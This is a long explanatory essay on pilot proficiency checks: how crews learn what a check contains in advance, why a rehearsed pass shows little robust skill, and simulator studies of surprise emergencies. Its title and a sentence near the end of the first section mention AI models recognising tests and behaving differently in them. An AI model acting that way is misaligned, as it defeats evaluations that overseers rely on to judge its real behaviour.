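# Predictable Proficiency Checks: Rehearsal, Unannounced and Surprise Scenarios, and AI Systems That Recognize Tests

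## What a proficiency check contains and how crews come to know it beforehand

A proficiency check is a recurring graded test that a pilot must pass to keep flying for an airline. Nuclear reactor operators face similar recurring tests. A pilot's check usually takes place in a full flight simulator, a working copy of the cockpit on a moving platform, where an examiner introduces failures and bad weather and grades the crew's response. Most of the check consists of maneuvers, which are defined flying tasks with a set standard, such as continuing a takeoff after an engine failure. Pilots often know much of the check beforehand because they have read the list of maneuvers, heard the briefing or talked to colleagues who flew the same session a week earlier.

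Section 121.441 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, available online in the eCFR, governs the traditional US check. A captain must have passed a check within the past 12 months in the type of airplane he or she flies, and within the past six months must have completed either another check or an approved simulator course. Other pilots need a check or a line-oriented training course (a simulator session flown like an ordinary trip) every 24 months, and a check or any approved simulator course every 12, so a first officer can in principle stay current on courses alone. Britain's current rule, the Civil Aviation Authority's *ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking* (2024), is stricter on this point, since a check normally stays valid for six months for captains and other pilots alike.

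In the United States, a check pilot grades the check unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sends its own evaluator. The FAA's *Removal of Check Pilot Medical Certificate Requirement* (2024) describes check pilots as airmen the agency has approved for their knowledge, experience and demonstrated ability to evaluate others. They decide whether a pilot may move from training to passenger flights, and later whether that pilot still meets the standard. British airlines use type rating examiners, or synthetic flight examiners, who test in simulators.

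A pilot who flies one maneuver poorly does not automatically fail, because the check pilot may give some training and have the pilot repeat the maneuver during the same check. If the performance is still unsatisfactory, the airline cannot use that pilot until he or she has passed a check. Lex Rock Heemstra, who over 12 years held more than 430 one-on-one sessions with pilots who had fallen short in the simulator or on the line, says such pilots are usually removed from flying until retraining succeeds. The worst outcome is dismissal, mostly for pilots with a long record of poor results.

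### The traditional check and its newer rivals

Appendix F to Part 121 of the US aviation regulations lists what the check must include: an examination on the airplane's systems, then takeoffs, instrument approaches, in-flight maneuvers and landings, and finally abnormal and emergency procedures.

The best-known item is the engine failure on takeoff. Every takeoff has a decision speed, V1, above which the airplane may be unable to stop within the runway, and a slightly higher safety speed, V2, at which it can climb with an engine out. The check pilot simulates a failure of the most critical engine between these speeds, and the pilot being checked has to keep the airplane straight, lift off and climb away. The check pilot picks the moment, but the window lasts only seconds, and the pilot being checked knows the failure will come at some point in the session.

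The pilot must also hand-fly an approach with one engine failed, using the instrument landing system, the radio beams that lead an airplane down to the runway. The engine should fail before the airplane starts onto its final approach course and stay failed until touchdown or through the missed approach, the climb back to altitude when the crew does not land. For stall prevention, the pilot lets the airplane slow until the first sign that the wing is about to lose lift, such as buffeting or a shaking control column, and recovers at once. Appendix F requires three such recoveries, with the airplane set up for takeoff, cruise and landing, though the check pilot may waive two of them.

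The European counterpart is the operator proficiency check. The CAA's *AMC1 ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking*, the British version of the European guidance, lists seven items for airplanes. The pilot abandons one takeoff and continues another in which an engine fails between V1 and V2. The pilot then flies one approach with vertical guidance (on one engine if the airplane has two) and one without it. At least one of these approaches must follow a performance-based navigation procedure. The last two items are a missed approach and a landing, both with an engine out. A pilot who had prepared for Appendix F would find little new in the list.

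Examiners have some freedom because the list in Appendix F is a minimum. The eCFR text also lets the check pilot fail an engine at any time during the check, and requires the check pilot to consider how the pilot being checked reasons about situations that no procedure covers. US law therefore leaves room for surprise even in the most traditional check, and the predictability comes largely from how airlines and examiners use the rule. Waivers only shorten the list. One exemption also makes the check easier to predict, because a captain who satisfactorily flew the landing with half the engines out at the last check may skip it at the next.

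Two newer schemes rely less on a fixed list. Under the Advanced Qualification Program (AQP), a voluntary US scheme, an airline uses data to design its own training and checking, with FAA approval. In the main graded session, the Line Operational Evaluation (LOE), the crew flies a complete, realistic flight in the simulator rather than a series of separate maneuvers.

Evidence-based training (EBT) builds recurrent training and assessment on operational data and on general competencies such as workload management and problem solving. Under the guidance of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), a large study of operational data determines which training topics take priority.

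The corresponding regime in nuclear power is requalification, the continuing training and testing that licensed reactor operators must pass. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a program that repeats at least every two years and includes a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test. Crews take much of the operating test in a control room simulator, and the examination rules limit how much earlier material a plant may reuse.

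### How crews come to know the content

The simplest way for crews to learn what a check contains is to read the published requirements. Anyone can read Appendix F, and the FAA's *Pilot Training and Checking* (2016), an advisory circular for airlines, covers the maneuvers for both training and checking in a single chapter, with procedures and performance criteria. The airline must build a training program that satisfies both Appendix E, the list for training, and Appendix F, the list for the check. A pilot therefore learns each maneuver in roughly the form the check pilot will later ask for. The European arrangement is similar. Under EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-ORO* (2022), an airline's syllabi for training and checking should list the items they cover, and further details may go into the operations manual, which crews use as their reference book.

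EBT has kept such lists too. The same EASA guidance gives airlines a minimum set of items to keep in the program, including the rejected takeoff, the failure of the critical engine between V1 and V2, and the engine-out approach, go-around and landing. Their stated purpose is to verify that the new grading system is accurate, but they also mean that a European pilot under EBT can still expect an engine failure after V1.

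In the briefing before a simulator flight, the instructor makes the published list specific by telling the crew what it will have to do. Thomas (2005), in *Error Management Training*, measured how much instructors disclose in these briefings. Trained observers sat in on 40 recurrent simulator sessions at one airline, from briefing to debriefing, each with a captain, a first officer and a single instructor. The airline ran its program in two-day blocks, with a line-oriented scenario and then a series of exercises on the first day, for training, and the proficiency check on the second. Thomas calls the check "high-jeopardy" because the pilots' qualifications depended on it.

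The observers found that instructors covered more of the syllabus in the briefing before a check than in the briefing before a training session. They briefed 69.5 percent of the exercises on the training day and 80.3 percent on the check day, a statistically significant difference across the 441 exercises compared (p < .05). Once the crew was in the simulator, instructors discussed fewer exercises during the check than during training, 46.6 percent compared with 62.9 percent.

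The data come from one airline and one fleet of short-haul jets, and the crews and instructors were volunteers who knew they were being observed. The two days also held different exercises. A line-oriented scenario is supposed to unfold like a real flight, so an instructor has good reason not to describe its events in advance, and that alone could account for some of the gap. The significance test also treats the 441 exercises as independent, though they came from 40 sessions, and an instructor who briefs one exercise fully will probably brief the next one fully too. The 11-point gap is therefore less certain than the p-value suggests. These problems cast less doubt on the finding that crews at this airline went into a proficiency check having been told about roughly four-fifths of its exercises by the person running the session.

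In those briefings, Thomas reports, instructors preparing crews for an engine failure at liftoff typically covered how to configure the airplane, how it would perform and the order of the drills. Some also pointed out the "gotchas", the places where crews commonly slip. Instructors rarely discussed how to diagnose a problem or reach a decision. Crews therefore learned details specific to that exercise and very little they could apply to a different one.

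Crews can also practice in training sessions close to the check. The CAA guidance allows an airline to combine simulator training with the proficiency check, and the Australian airline scheduled the two back to back in a two-day block. Systems failures and non-normal maneuvers appeared on both days, but the engine failure and the rejected takeoff appeared only in the second day's outline. The US provision for training during the check goes further in one respect, because a pilot who repeats a failed maneuver has already seen the exact version that will determine the grade.

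Airlines also tend to work from a small stock of scenarios. In the simplest form of EBT that EASA describes, an airline writes one syllabus for all its pilots, so every crew receives the same module in a given period. EASA's guidance suggests giving different crews different scenario elements so that pilots do not know all the details of the session beforehand. Under the CAA guidance, airlines cover every major system failure in training over three years, so a pilot who remembers the first two years can make a fair guess at what the third will contain.

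Colleagues can often supply what the syllabus and the briefing leave out. Crews at AQP airlines have passed scenarios on to one another, and Heemstra reports that pilots also share examiners' reputations. At the two airlines where he worked, Emirates and Qatar Airways, pilots nicknamed the harsh examiners "The Hacker" and the lenient ones "Father Christmas". Pilots who had failed admitted to Heemstra that they had adjusted their preparation to the examiner on the roster, and one considered calling in sick. These recollections from one practitioner show that pilots trade information about checks and act on it, but they are drawn from pilots who had done badly and cannot show how common the habit is among those who pass.

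Heemstra reports that during a year of classes that reached 4,500 pilots, instructors asked for the nine competencies against which EBT grades performance, and the vast majority could name only a few. These pilots had apparently not studied the marking scheme, even though it was available to them. Many still earned good grades, which Heemstra finds somewhat reassuring because it suggests that the competencies describe good flying and are not merely terms that candidates memorize for the check.

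Finally, even a crew that had read and heard nothing about a check would expect trouble in it. By Heemstra's account, a single session holds far more emergencies than most pilots meet in a lifetime, one after another until the syllabus is complete. In the Australian sessions, crews detected 97.6 percent of the events within a minute and missed fewer than one in a hundred. On ordinary flights, crews typically miss somewhat more, though still under 10 percent. Thomas attributes the quick detection to how strongly crews expect problems in a simulator. That is plausible, but an engine failure is also much harder to overlook than the small threats of a routine flight, and the study did not separate the two explanations.

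### Why the check stays predictable

None of this is cheating, and there are good reasons to let pilots know what is coming, including equal treatment. Pilots can lose their work if they fail a check, so they are unlikely to accept a system in which one captain gets an engine failure in clear weather and another gets a double hydraulic failure at night.

Grades are hard to compare even when pilots fly the same maneuvers. Across roughly 34,000 graded simulator events, Heemstra found that pilots of four-engine airplanes scored about 10 to 15 percent higher on average than pilots of twins. He attributes this to the engine failure, which leaves a twin with much less margin for error. If grades for nominally the same maneuver can differ that much between airplane types, letting scenarios vary freely would make it very hard to compare one pilot's grade with another's.

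A standard list also protects check pilots when they have to fail someone. When the maneuver and its tolerances are public, a check pilot can show what the standard was and by how much the pilot missed it. If the scenario were improvised, they would soon be arguing about whether it was fair. Cost is another reason to use a standard list. The Australian sessions ran for four hours, during which the airline was paying for a simulator, two pilots and an instructor. A familiar sequence fits into that time, whereas someone has to write each new scenario, try it out and teach the instructors to grade it.

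Safety is one reason crews are briefed beforehand. If no simulator is available and the crew must practice an emergency in the airplane, the CAA guidance requires a comprehensive briefing first, since a real failure might occur during the simulated one. A simulator removes that danger, so this reason for telling the crew everything doesn't apply there.

The best-supported argument for predictable checks is that they give pilots practice. Some emergencies are so rare and leave so little time that pilots need to have the response ready. They cannot rehearse an engine failure with passengers aboard, so the CAA guidance treats checks as well as training as a chance to practice procedures that seldom arise in normal operations. Crews can evidently still fail at maneuvers they know. In Thomas's sessions, counting both days, qualified crews made at least one error in a third of the engine failures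 on takeoff and in 34.2 percent of the approaches with asymmetric power, though many of the errors had no consequence. A pilot who cannot handle an expected engine failure is unlikely to manage an unexpected one, and to that extent a pass on a known test is informative.

US regulators have not applied this reasoning everywhere. Part 121 also requires evacuation demonstrations, in which an airline shows that its crew and equipment can empty an airplane in an emergency. Under the eCFR text of Appendix D, the airline may not practice, rehearse or even describe the demonstration for the participants, and nobody who has been in one within the past six months may take part. Neither crew nor passengers may know in advance which exits will work. If safety equipment on the ground might reveal this, the airline must black out the windows or place the equipment at every exit. An evacuation demonstration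 tests an airline's procedures and equipment, while a proficiency check also has to maintain an individual's skills. Still, these rules show that regulators know how to keep a test unrehearsed when they want the result to show what would happen in a real emergency.

A pilot's real emergency may not be on any list. Fletcher (2017), in *Pilot training review*, a survey of the training literature for the CAA, notes that pilots can no longer be trained for every eventuality in a modern cockpit. The maneuvers in the check are therefore a small and well-publicized sample of what might happen, from which the examiner has to judge how the pilot would handle everything else. This raises the question of what passing a known test shows about conduct in an unknown situation. The same question now arises for AI models, some of which can recognize a test and behave differently in it.

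## Why a rehearsed pass says little about robust skill

A pilot has robust skill if they can handle an event when its timing, form and setting differ from those practiced. Real emergencies usually differ in at least one of these ways. When the pilot knows the event beforehand, an examiner sees little of this skill, because much of the difficulty in an emergency is working out what has happened and what to do.

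### The steps of an emergency response

Suppose an engine fails just after V1. The pilot first has to notice that something is wrong, perhaps from a bang or the nose swinging to one side. Next, the pilot has to identify the problem, which could be a failed engine or a burst tire, and if an engine has failed, which one. The pilot then chooses a response, in this case to continue the takeoff, and carries it out. If the airplane does not behave as expected, for example because a second system has failed too, the pilot has to adapt.

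A known check removes much of this work. The pilot expects an engine failure and only has to identify which engine has failed. Appendix F places the failure after V1, so the pilot doesn't have to decide whether to stop or continue. The standard procedure works, so the pilot seldom has to adapt it, and the check fully tests only the flying itself.

Pilots sometimes know even more than this. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a check flight at Airnorth, an airline that required briefings to cover the maneuvers and how the check pilot would simulate the engine failure on takeoff. Before takeoff, the check captain also told the tower controller that the flight would include a simulated engine failure on departure.

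Accident records show how much the missing steps matter. *Propulsion System Malfunction Plus Inappropriate Crew Response* (Sallee and Gibbons, 1998) reports a joint study by the American and European aerospace industry associations. The study group collected accidents and incidents in which one engine malfunctioned and the crew mishandled it, though they should have been able to cope. Human factors specialists examined 79 events involving turbofans, the engines of most airliners, and found 218 crew errors, an average of 2.8 per event. They sorted the errors into categories that match the first four steps above.

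| Step | What a known check leaves of it | Errors in the 79 events |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Little, since the pilot is waiting for the failure | 18 (8%) |
| Identify | Which engine has failed | 81 (37%) |
| Choose a response | Almost nothing | 47 (22%) |
| Carry it out | All of it | 72 (33%) |
| Adapt | Little, since the standard response works | No separate count |

Two-thirds of the errors therefore occurred in steps that pilots can largely skip when they know what a check will contain. Errors of interpretation occurred in 58 of the 79 events and errors of execution in 47. The sample includes only events that went wrong, so it cannot be used to estimate how often crews misread a failure. The study group found that crews recognize and handle the vast majority of engine malfunctions properly. The specialists also had to infer what the pilots were thinking from event summaries. Still, a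 third of the errors were in execution, so the part of the response that examiners do see is not trivial.

Training helps to explain the pattern. In most of the turbofan events, the first sign was extreme vibration or a noise so loud that Sallee and Gibbons compare it to a shotgun blast ten feet away. The crews had never experienced anything like it, and many simulators did not reproduce it. On turboprops, many operators trained only to the minimum needed to pass the "V1 cut", the engine failure on takeoff. Instructors simulated a failure in flight by pulling back a power lever, which was the pilot's main cue, so a pilot could finish training without ever having to identify a failed engine.

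The industry has since addressed part of this. ATA/FAA's *Turbofan Engine Malfunction Recognition and Response* (2009) describes new training material on recognizing malfunctions and a package for making simulated malfunctions more realistic. A later review hosted by the FAA covered the most severe events from 2001 to 2012 and still found problems with crews' responses to engine malfunctions, though such operational problems mattered most in fleets outside the Part 121 airline rules.

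### How a pilot reads the situation

Psychologists call the work of noticing and identifying "sensemaking". Gary Klein, Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman introduced the *Data-Frame Theory* of sensemaking in 2006. A frame is an explanation of what a person has observed, and it guides their search for more information. People fit new observations into the frame they have, but they also build or change frames to fit what they observe. A pilot who thinks "engine failure" will look at the engine instruments, and should drop the idea if both engines are running normally.

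Practice in flying on one engine does not teach a pilot to recognize when an engine has not failed. The accident that led to the industry study shows what can happen when a pilot gets this wrong. In December 1994, a Jetstream 31 turboprop crashed at Raleigh-Durham, killing 15 people, including both pilots. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the pilot had mistakenly assumed an engine had failed and then did not respond properly. The board's findings strongly suggested that he had misread a warning light meant to show that a recovery function had activated.

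The theory has less direct evidence than its popularity suggests. In *FOCUS*, a technical report for the US Army, Sieck, Klein and colleagues found that their data appeared to support the theory and judged it quite useful for military applications. Klein helped to create the theory, so this is not an independent test. It is easier to accept the narrower claim needed here, that a briefing gives the pilot the right frame before the event begins, so the examiner cannot tell whether the pilot would have found it unaided.

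An examiner also cannot safely infer this ability from general experience. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, an FAA-funded review, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) distinguish domain expertise, which is knowledge of the facts and procedures of flying, from judgment expertise, which includes applying that knowledge to new situations and changing a plan that no longer fits. Experts in many fields notice patterns that novices miss, but some use these cues more flexibly than others when events surprise them. A known check mainly shows the examiner a pilot's domain expertise.

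### Varied and mixed practice

How a pilot practices may also affect how well a skill carries over to a new situation. In varied practice, the learner practices several versions of one task. Kerr and Booth (1978), in *Specific and varied practice of motor skill*, tested this with 64 children aged 8 to 12 in a 12-week physical education program. Among the younger children, one group practiced throwing from three feet and the other from two and four feet, and then both were tested at three feet. For the older children, each distance was one foot longer. At both ages, the children who had practiced at varied distances did better, even though the others had practiced at the distance tested.

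The usual explanation is that varied practice teaches a general rule linking effort to distance. But the participants were beginners learning a simple throw, and the test distance lay between the two they had practiced. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how airline captains would handle a failure unlike any they had practiced.

In mixed practice, a learner switches between tasks in random order, whereas in blocked practice the learner finishes all the repetitions of one task before starting the next. Random order usually makes practice harder but later performance better, an effect called contextual interference. *High contextual interference improves retention in motor learning* (Czyż, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) describes the classic experiment by Shea and Morgan, in which people learned three tasks that involved knocking down small barriers in a set order. The blocked group was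 faster during practice but slowest when the researchers later tested everyone in random order.

The reversal is the most important part of this result for proficiency checks, because someone who watched only the practice sessions would have picked the wrong group as the better learners. When a check follows a day of training on similar exercises, as at the Australian airline Thomas studied, performance may overstate lasting skill.

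It is uncertain how far this applies to pilots. *The effect of contextual interference on transfer in motor learning* (Czyż, Wójcik and Solarská, 2024) pooled 34 studies, with 1,421 participants, in which people practiced in one of the two orders and tried a new version of the task at least a day later. Random practice gave an average advantage of 0.55 standard deviations, usually considered a medium effect. The advantage was 0.75 in the laboratory, but only 0.34 and not statistically significant in applied settings such as sports. The reviewers rated none of the studies as strong and only two as moderate. The companion review, on retention of the practiced tasks themselves, found almost no benefit in applied settings.

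Individual studies disagree too. In *Effect of Contextual Interference and Differential Learning on Motor Skill Development*, novice basketball players who practiced jump shots in blocks did best during training but worse than the random-practice group afterward, much like Shea and Morgan's participants. But in *The effect of enhanced variability after performance stabilization through constant practice* (Ruano, Caballero and Moreno, 2022), 32 adults threw a virtual ball at a target, and varied practice brought no significant improvement over constant practice. The two-handed tasks in *Relationship between skill training and skill transfer* produced evidence against the idea that more varied training transfers better.

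This research therefore gives good reason to distrust performance during practice as a measure of learning, but weaker reason to expect that varied training will fix the problem. None of these studies tested pilots, though a separate simulator experiment with airline pilots found a large benefit from unpredictable and varied practice.

### What repetition does well

Repetition helps when the emergency resembles the drill. *Applying different levels of practice variability for motor learning* cites evidence that constant practice suits tests held under the same conditions as the practice. After massive repetition, people can become unusually good at one exact version of a movement, which researchers call an "especial skill". Repeated practice suits an engine failure on takeoff better than it suits most other emergencies, because the failure always happens on or just above a runway and the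 pilot has only seconds to respond.

Military pilots have taken the idea much further than airlines. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) describes a 1979 study of "BOLDFACE" training, in which pilots memorized the first actions for certain emergencies. They reviewed every item at least three times a month and took a test at least monthly, and those who failed could be suspended from flying. The method worked for malfunctions with predictable signs. The study concluded that it complemented training built on realistic scenarios and that pilots needed both.

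Airline pilots repeat such items far less often. According to research that Chandra and colleagues review, pilots study the actions they must know by heart only before a proficiency check, usually every 6 or 12 months. A check pilot therefore probably sees this knowledge near its best. In the same research, 16 Boeing 737 pilots who were not expecting a memory test had trouble identifying failures and choosing the right procedure, even though they were under little stress and had a poster of the cockpit in front of them.

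Telling people what a test involves can also make it a better measure. Hancock and colleagues cite studies of assessment centers, where employers test job applicants with practical exercises. When applicants knew which abilities the assessors were looking for, the exercises measured those abilities more accurately, presumably because applicants no longer had to guess. If an airline wants to know whether a pilot can control an airplane on one engine, it makes sense to brief the pilot first. The result is misleading only if the airline treats it as evidence that the pilot would recognize and manage an unfamiliar failure.

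### How much a pass proves: an invented example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose 70 percent of an airline's pilots have robust skill. On a known check, 99 percent of them pass, and 95 percent of the others do too because they have rehearsed the maneuver. On an unfamiliar version of the same emergency, 90 percent of the pilots with robust skill pass, but only 30 percent of the others do.

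Bayes' rule gives the probability that a pilot who passed has robust skill. Writing R for robust skill, the rule is:

P(R | pass) = P(pass | R) × P(R) ÷ [P(pass | R) × P(R) + P(pass | not R) × P(not R)]

The top of the fraction is the share of all pilots who have the skill and pass. The bottom is the share who pass with or without it. For the known check this gives 0.693 ÷ 0.978, or about 71 percent, barely above the 70 percent the airline started with. For the unfamiliar version it gives 0.63 ÷ 0.72, or 87.5 percent. The same figures for 1,000 pilots are:

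| | Known check | Unfamiliar version |
|---|---|---|
| Pass, with robust skill (of 700) | 693 | 630 |
| Pass, without it (of 300) | 285 | 90 |
| Chance that a pilot who passed has robust skill | 71% | 87.5% |
| Fail, with robust skill | 7 | 70 |
| Fail, without it | 15 | 210 |

The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the pass rate among pilots with the skill divided by the pass rate among those without it. If the ratio is 1, a pass provides no information. The ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or 1.04, for the known check and 0.90 ÷ 0.30, or 3, for the unfamiliar version. Multiplying the starting odds of 7 to 3 by the ratio gives the new odds. A pass on the unfamiliar version therefore raises the odds to 7 to 1, a probability of 87.5 percent that the pilot has the skill.

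Stricter grading does not necessarily help. If tighter tolerances cut the pass rates on the known check to 80 and 77 percent, the ratio would still be about 1.04, and the airline would fail more pilots of both kinds. Repeating the check raises the estimate only slowly. Ten passes in a row, or five years of checks at six-month intervals, would raise it to about 78 percent if each result were independent of the last. The real gain would be smaller, because a pilot who can pass the rehearsed version once can probably pass it again.

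A failure on the known check is much more informative than a pass. It lowers the estimated chance that a pilot has robust skill from 70 percent to about 32 percent, because pilots without robust skill are five times as likely to fail. But only 22 pilots in 1,000 fail, so the airline learns little about the other 978.

The unfamiliar version wrongly fails 10 percent of the pilots who have the skill. That is 70 of every 1,000 pilots tested, compared with 7 on the known check, and they make up a quarter of everyone who fails. But the unfamiliar version also passes 195 fewer pilots who lack robust skill. An airline might accept that tradeoff if pilots who failed got another simulator session, but it would be much harder to defend if they lost their jobs.

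## Pilots tested on expected and unexpected versions of the same emergency

The pass rates in that example were invented, but several research groups have measured real ones in simulators. They gave pilots an emergency as a drill, then the same kind of emergency without warning or in an unfamiliar form. The pilots usually did worse on the second version. The reason is harder to establish, because a surprise emergency is often more difficult in other ways too.

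### Familiar and unfamiliar emergencies in the Boeing 747

The best-known experiment appears in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), by NASA research psychologist Steve Casner and airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams. They tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a high-fidelity simulator. They first presented emergencies as the pilots had practiced them in training, and all 18 pilots responded correctly to each one, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. They then presented the same emergencies in ways the pilots had not met in training, and the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors.

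The emergencies were a stall, an engine failure and wind shear (a sudden change in the wind). Haslbeck, Gontar and Schubert add in *How Can Procedures and Checklists Help Pilots in Abnormal Flight Situations?* that the pilots' actions, decisions and flying varied more than one would expect from watching recurrent training. The pilots also responded more slowly when an event was unexpected.

All 18 pilots passed the first part, so the likelihood ratio was exactly 1, and passing the drill gave no information about which pilots would cope with the unfamiliar version in the second part. With so few pilots, the true pass rate could be lower than 100 percent. If it were 85 percent, all 18 would still pass about one time in 20.

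The press release does not give the number of pilots who made errors in each unfamiliar event, so it is better evidence that pilots did worse in those events than of how much worse they did. Geven blames a lack of practice in recognizing emergencies, while Williams points to the difficulty of staying calm. Either explanation could be right, because the unfamiliar versions changed the whole situation, not just the timing. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) also note in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* that Casner's team did not report checking whether the pilots were surprised.

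### The same stall with and without warning

Landman and colleagues designed an experiment on stall recovery to fill these gaps. To recover from a stall, the pilot has to lower the nose so that the wings meet the air at a shallower angle. The researchers recruited 20 airline pilots, who had flown almost 7,000 hours on average, and excluded simulator instructors and anyone with experience of military flying, aerobatics or gliders.

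Each pilot heard a briefing on the FAA's recommended recovery procedure and then practiced recovering from eight upsets, four of them stalls. The pilots repeated the last stall until they could push the nose down quickly and firmly enough. The researchers then moved from practice to the test without telling the pilots.

Each pilot flew the same stall twice, once with warning and once as a surprise. A strong tailwind took 75 knots off the airspeed in five seconds, while the simulator silently adjusted the trim to push the nose up. In one run, the researchers told the pilot that the stall would come as the airplane crossed a landmark. In the other, they said that the stall exercises were over and that the next part of the study concerned illusions of movement. The pilot was to start a climb at the landmark and pay attention to how it felt. Just before the landmark, they asked for a rating on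 a motion sickness scale mounted beside the throttles, and the stall began while the pilot was looking at it. Some pilots flew the announced stall first and others flew it second, but the order made no significant difference.

The researchers used the simulator's recordings to score four steps of the recovery. The table's last column gives the effect size in standard deviations, where 0.8 or more usually counts as large.

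| Step | Pilots who met the standard with warning (of 20) | Without warning (of 20) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle first | 11 | 6 | 0.69 |
| Lower the nose before correcting a roll | 16 | 6 | 1.23 |
| Keep the nose down long enough to end the stall warning and avoid another | 10 | 5 | 0.61 |
| Use the trim to help lower the nose | 9 | 3 | 0.85 |

On average, pilots met 2.3 of the four standards with warning and 1.0 without it. Fourteen pilots did worse without warning, six did equally well and none did better. If the warning had made no difference, a result as lopsided as 14 to 0 would occur about once in 8,000 experiments. The small sample therefore doesn't seriously weaken the main finding, though it leaves the exact size of the effect uncertain.

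The second row is the most useful for judging a proficiency check. Sixteen pilots lowered the nose first when they expected the stall, but only six did so when it surprised them. At least 10 of the 16 who got this step right on the announced stall got it wrong on the unannounced one. An examiner who saw only the announced stall could not have told which pilots those were.

Still, every pilot recovered from both stalls, and none came close to a critical safety limit. The average loss of altitude rose by about 12 percent when the stall was unexpected, from 1,508 to 1,693 feet. The pilots were not fully proficient to begin with, since only half of them met the third standard even with warning. Landman and colleagues accept that more thorough training might have made the recovery resistant to surprise. Each pilot also flew without a colleague, who on an airliner might have caught a mistake.

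### Was the surprise version harder?

The two stalls began in exactly the same way, but the pilots took 4.1 seconds to respond to the surprise stall and 2.0 seconds to the announced one. Landman and colleagues warn that the pilots were looking at the sickness scale when the surprise stall began, and that this distraction probably affected the response times and altitude losses.

The distraction may also have affected the scored steps. The simulated airplane tended to drop a wing if the pilot did not stop the stall early, so a pilot who looked up two seconds late could have a steeper bank to correct. In the recording of one surprise stall, a bank developed before the pilot acted. He then failed the second standard because he pushed the nose down and rolled hard at the same time. The drop from 16 pilots to six was therefore probably due partly to distraction as well as surprise. But distraction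 is part of many real emergencies, and pilots in the study described this one as realistic.

The pilots' ratings suggest that the deception worked. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated their surprise at 8.4 for the unannounced stall and 1.4 for the announced one. Their anxiety ratings did not differ significantly, and their heart rates rose by about 14 beats a minute in both, which suggests that fear was not the main cause of the errors. A simulator cannot show how much fear would add in a real stall. One pilot said he had a different "mental image" of what was coming and had to switch, which fits the idea that a briefing supplies the right frame in advance.

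### A surprise stall before the training

Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues (2014), in *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, used a more realistic flight and a larger sample. They mainly compared ways of simulating a stall, but they began with an unannounced one. The 45 participants flew for nine airlines, and all were qualified on the Boeing 737. Before they entered the simulator, an experimenter briefed them on the new recovery procedure, which calls for lowering the nose before adding power.

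The researchers then described the first flight as a familiarization task, an approach to Reagan National Airport in Washington that would end in a missed approach. The pilots never reached the missed approach because, at 2,100 feet, the simulator added a 74-knot tailwind over five seconds, which was enough to stall the airplane before most of them could prevent it.

Only 10 of the 45 pilots followed the recovery procedure completely. Nineteen followed its most important step, which was to keep the nose down until the stall warning stopped. All 45 recovered, but one rolled the airplane to 90 degrees, and another, who started about 1,950 feet above the ground, lost nearly 1,700 feet. One pilot repeatedly said "get the nose down" without doing it, and said afterward that he could not make himself do what he knew he should.

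All the pilots agreed that the stall had surprised them, and 37 agreed strongly. They knew the study was about stalls and had just heard how to recover from one, so researchers can evidently surprise pilots in a simulator without hiding the study's subject.

After the surprise, the pilots trained on announced stalls until an instructor judged them proficient, and then took a check on the same maneuvers. The average pilot received one of the top two ratings on a six-point scale. This result is not directly comparable with the 10 out of 45, because the pilots had by then practiced several times with an instructor, and the stalls were different. Many of them had not been proficient on their first training run either, even though they knew a stall was coming. Schroeder and colleagues attribute part of the problem to airline training, which for years had taught pilots to recover by adding power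 and losing as little altitude as possible.

Landman and colleagues similarly criticize the study for having no control condition to show how much of the poor performance was due to surprise. The result of 10 out of 45 is therefore a useful estimate of how briefed but unpracticed pilots handled an unexpected stall, but it doesn't measure the effect of surprise alone. The smaller Dutch experiment is better evidence of that effect. The check at the end does resemble an airline's usual arrangement.

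### Later and contrary results

Most later studies found similar results, though few tested airline pilots. Kinney (2018), in *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise*, tested university students and general aviation pilots, who fly outside the airlines and the military. Each group flew expected and unexpected versions of an engine failure and a stall in a simulator without motion. Both groups performed worse in the unexpected versions. The pilots' eye movements suggested that their attention narrowed during the engine failure and that they did not recognize what was happening during the stall.

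In Kinney's data, poor performance was not associated with higher arousal, which agrees with the Dutch finding on anxiety. Performance also did not differ significantly between students, less experienced pilots and pilots with commercial licenses. Ordinary experience may offer little protection against surprise, or the study may have been too small or its measures too coarse to detect a difference.

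At least one paper, *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* (Peng, Niu and colleagues, 2025), cites a contrary result from an earlier study, which found no significant difference in performance between expected and unexpected conditions. But the paper gives no details, and its preceding paragraph cites the same study as evidence that unexpected events slow pilots down and lead to errors. The citation is therefore weak evidence for either side.

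Their own experiments examined whether urgency matters as well as surprise. In the first, 27 trainee pilots in a simulated single-engine Cessna faced an unexpected instrument failure, which needed no immediate action, and an unexpected stall, which did. The trainees strayed 0.45 standard deviations further from their assigned heading, altitude and speed in the stall than in the instrument failure. In the second, with 25 trainees in a twin-engine airplane, an unexpected engine failure impaired performance much more than a minor instrument fault did.

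However, both urgent events disturb the airplane's path. A stalled airplane loses height even if the pilot recovers perfectly, so the measured error would be larger even without surprise. Peng and colleagues also did not test announced versions of the same events. Their results make it plausible that surprise does the most harm when pilots have little time to recover from it, but do not establish this.

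*Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (2026) found that pilots who were more strongly startled were slower on a second task, responding to sounds. But the most startling scenarios did not reliably have the slowest responses, because differences in workload and manual control mattered more. If an examiner makes a scenario both surprising and busy, it will therefore be hard to tell which of the two caused a poor result.

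Nobody has combined these experiments into a single estimate, and Hancock and colleagues judged in 2022 that a formal meta-analysis of the field was not possible. The studies use different events and measures, and several measure how closely pilots followed a procedure, which is not the same as whether the flight ended safely.

### An unknown emergency with little fuel

All the emergencies so far have a standard response that the pilot could in principle remember. Haslbeck and colleagues designed an emergency that would probably leave the crew too little time to complete the standard procedures. Sixty airline crews flew it, some in an Airbus A340 approaching New York and others in an A320 approaching Nice.

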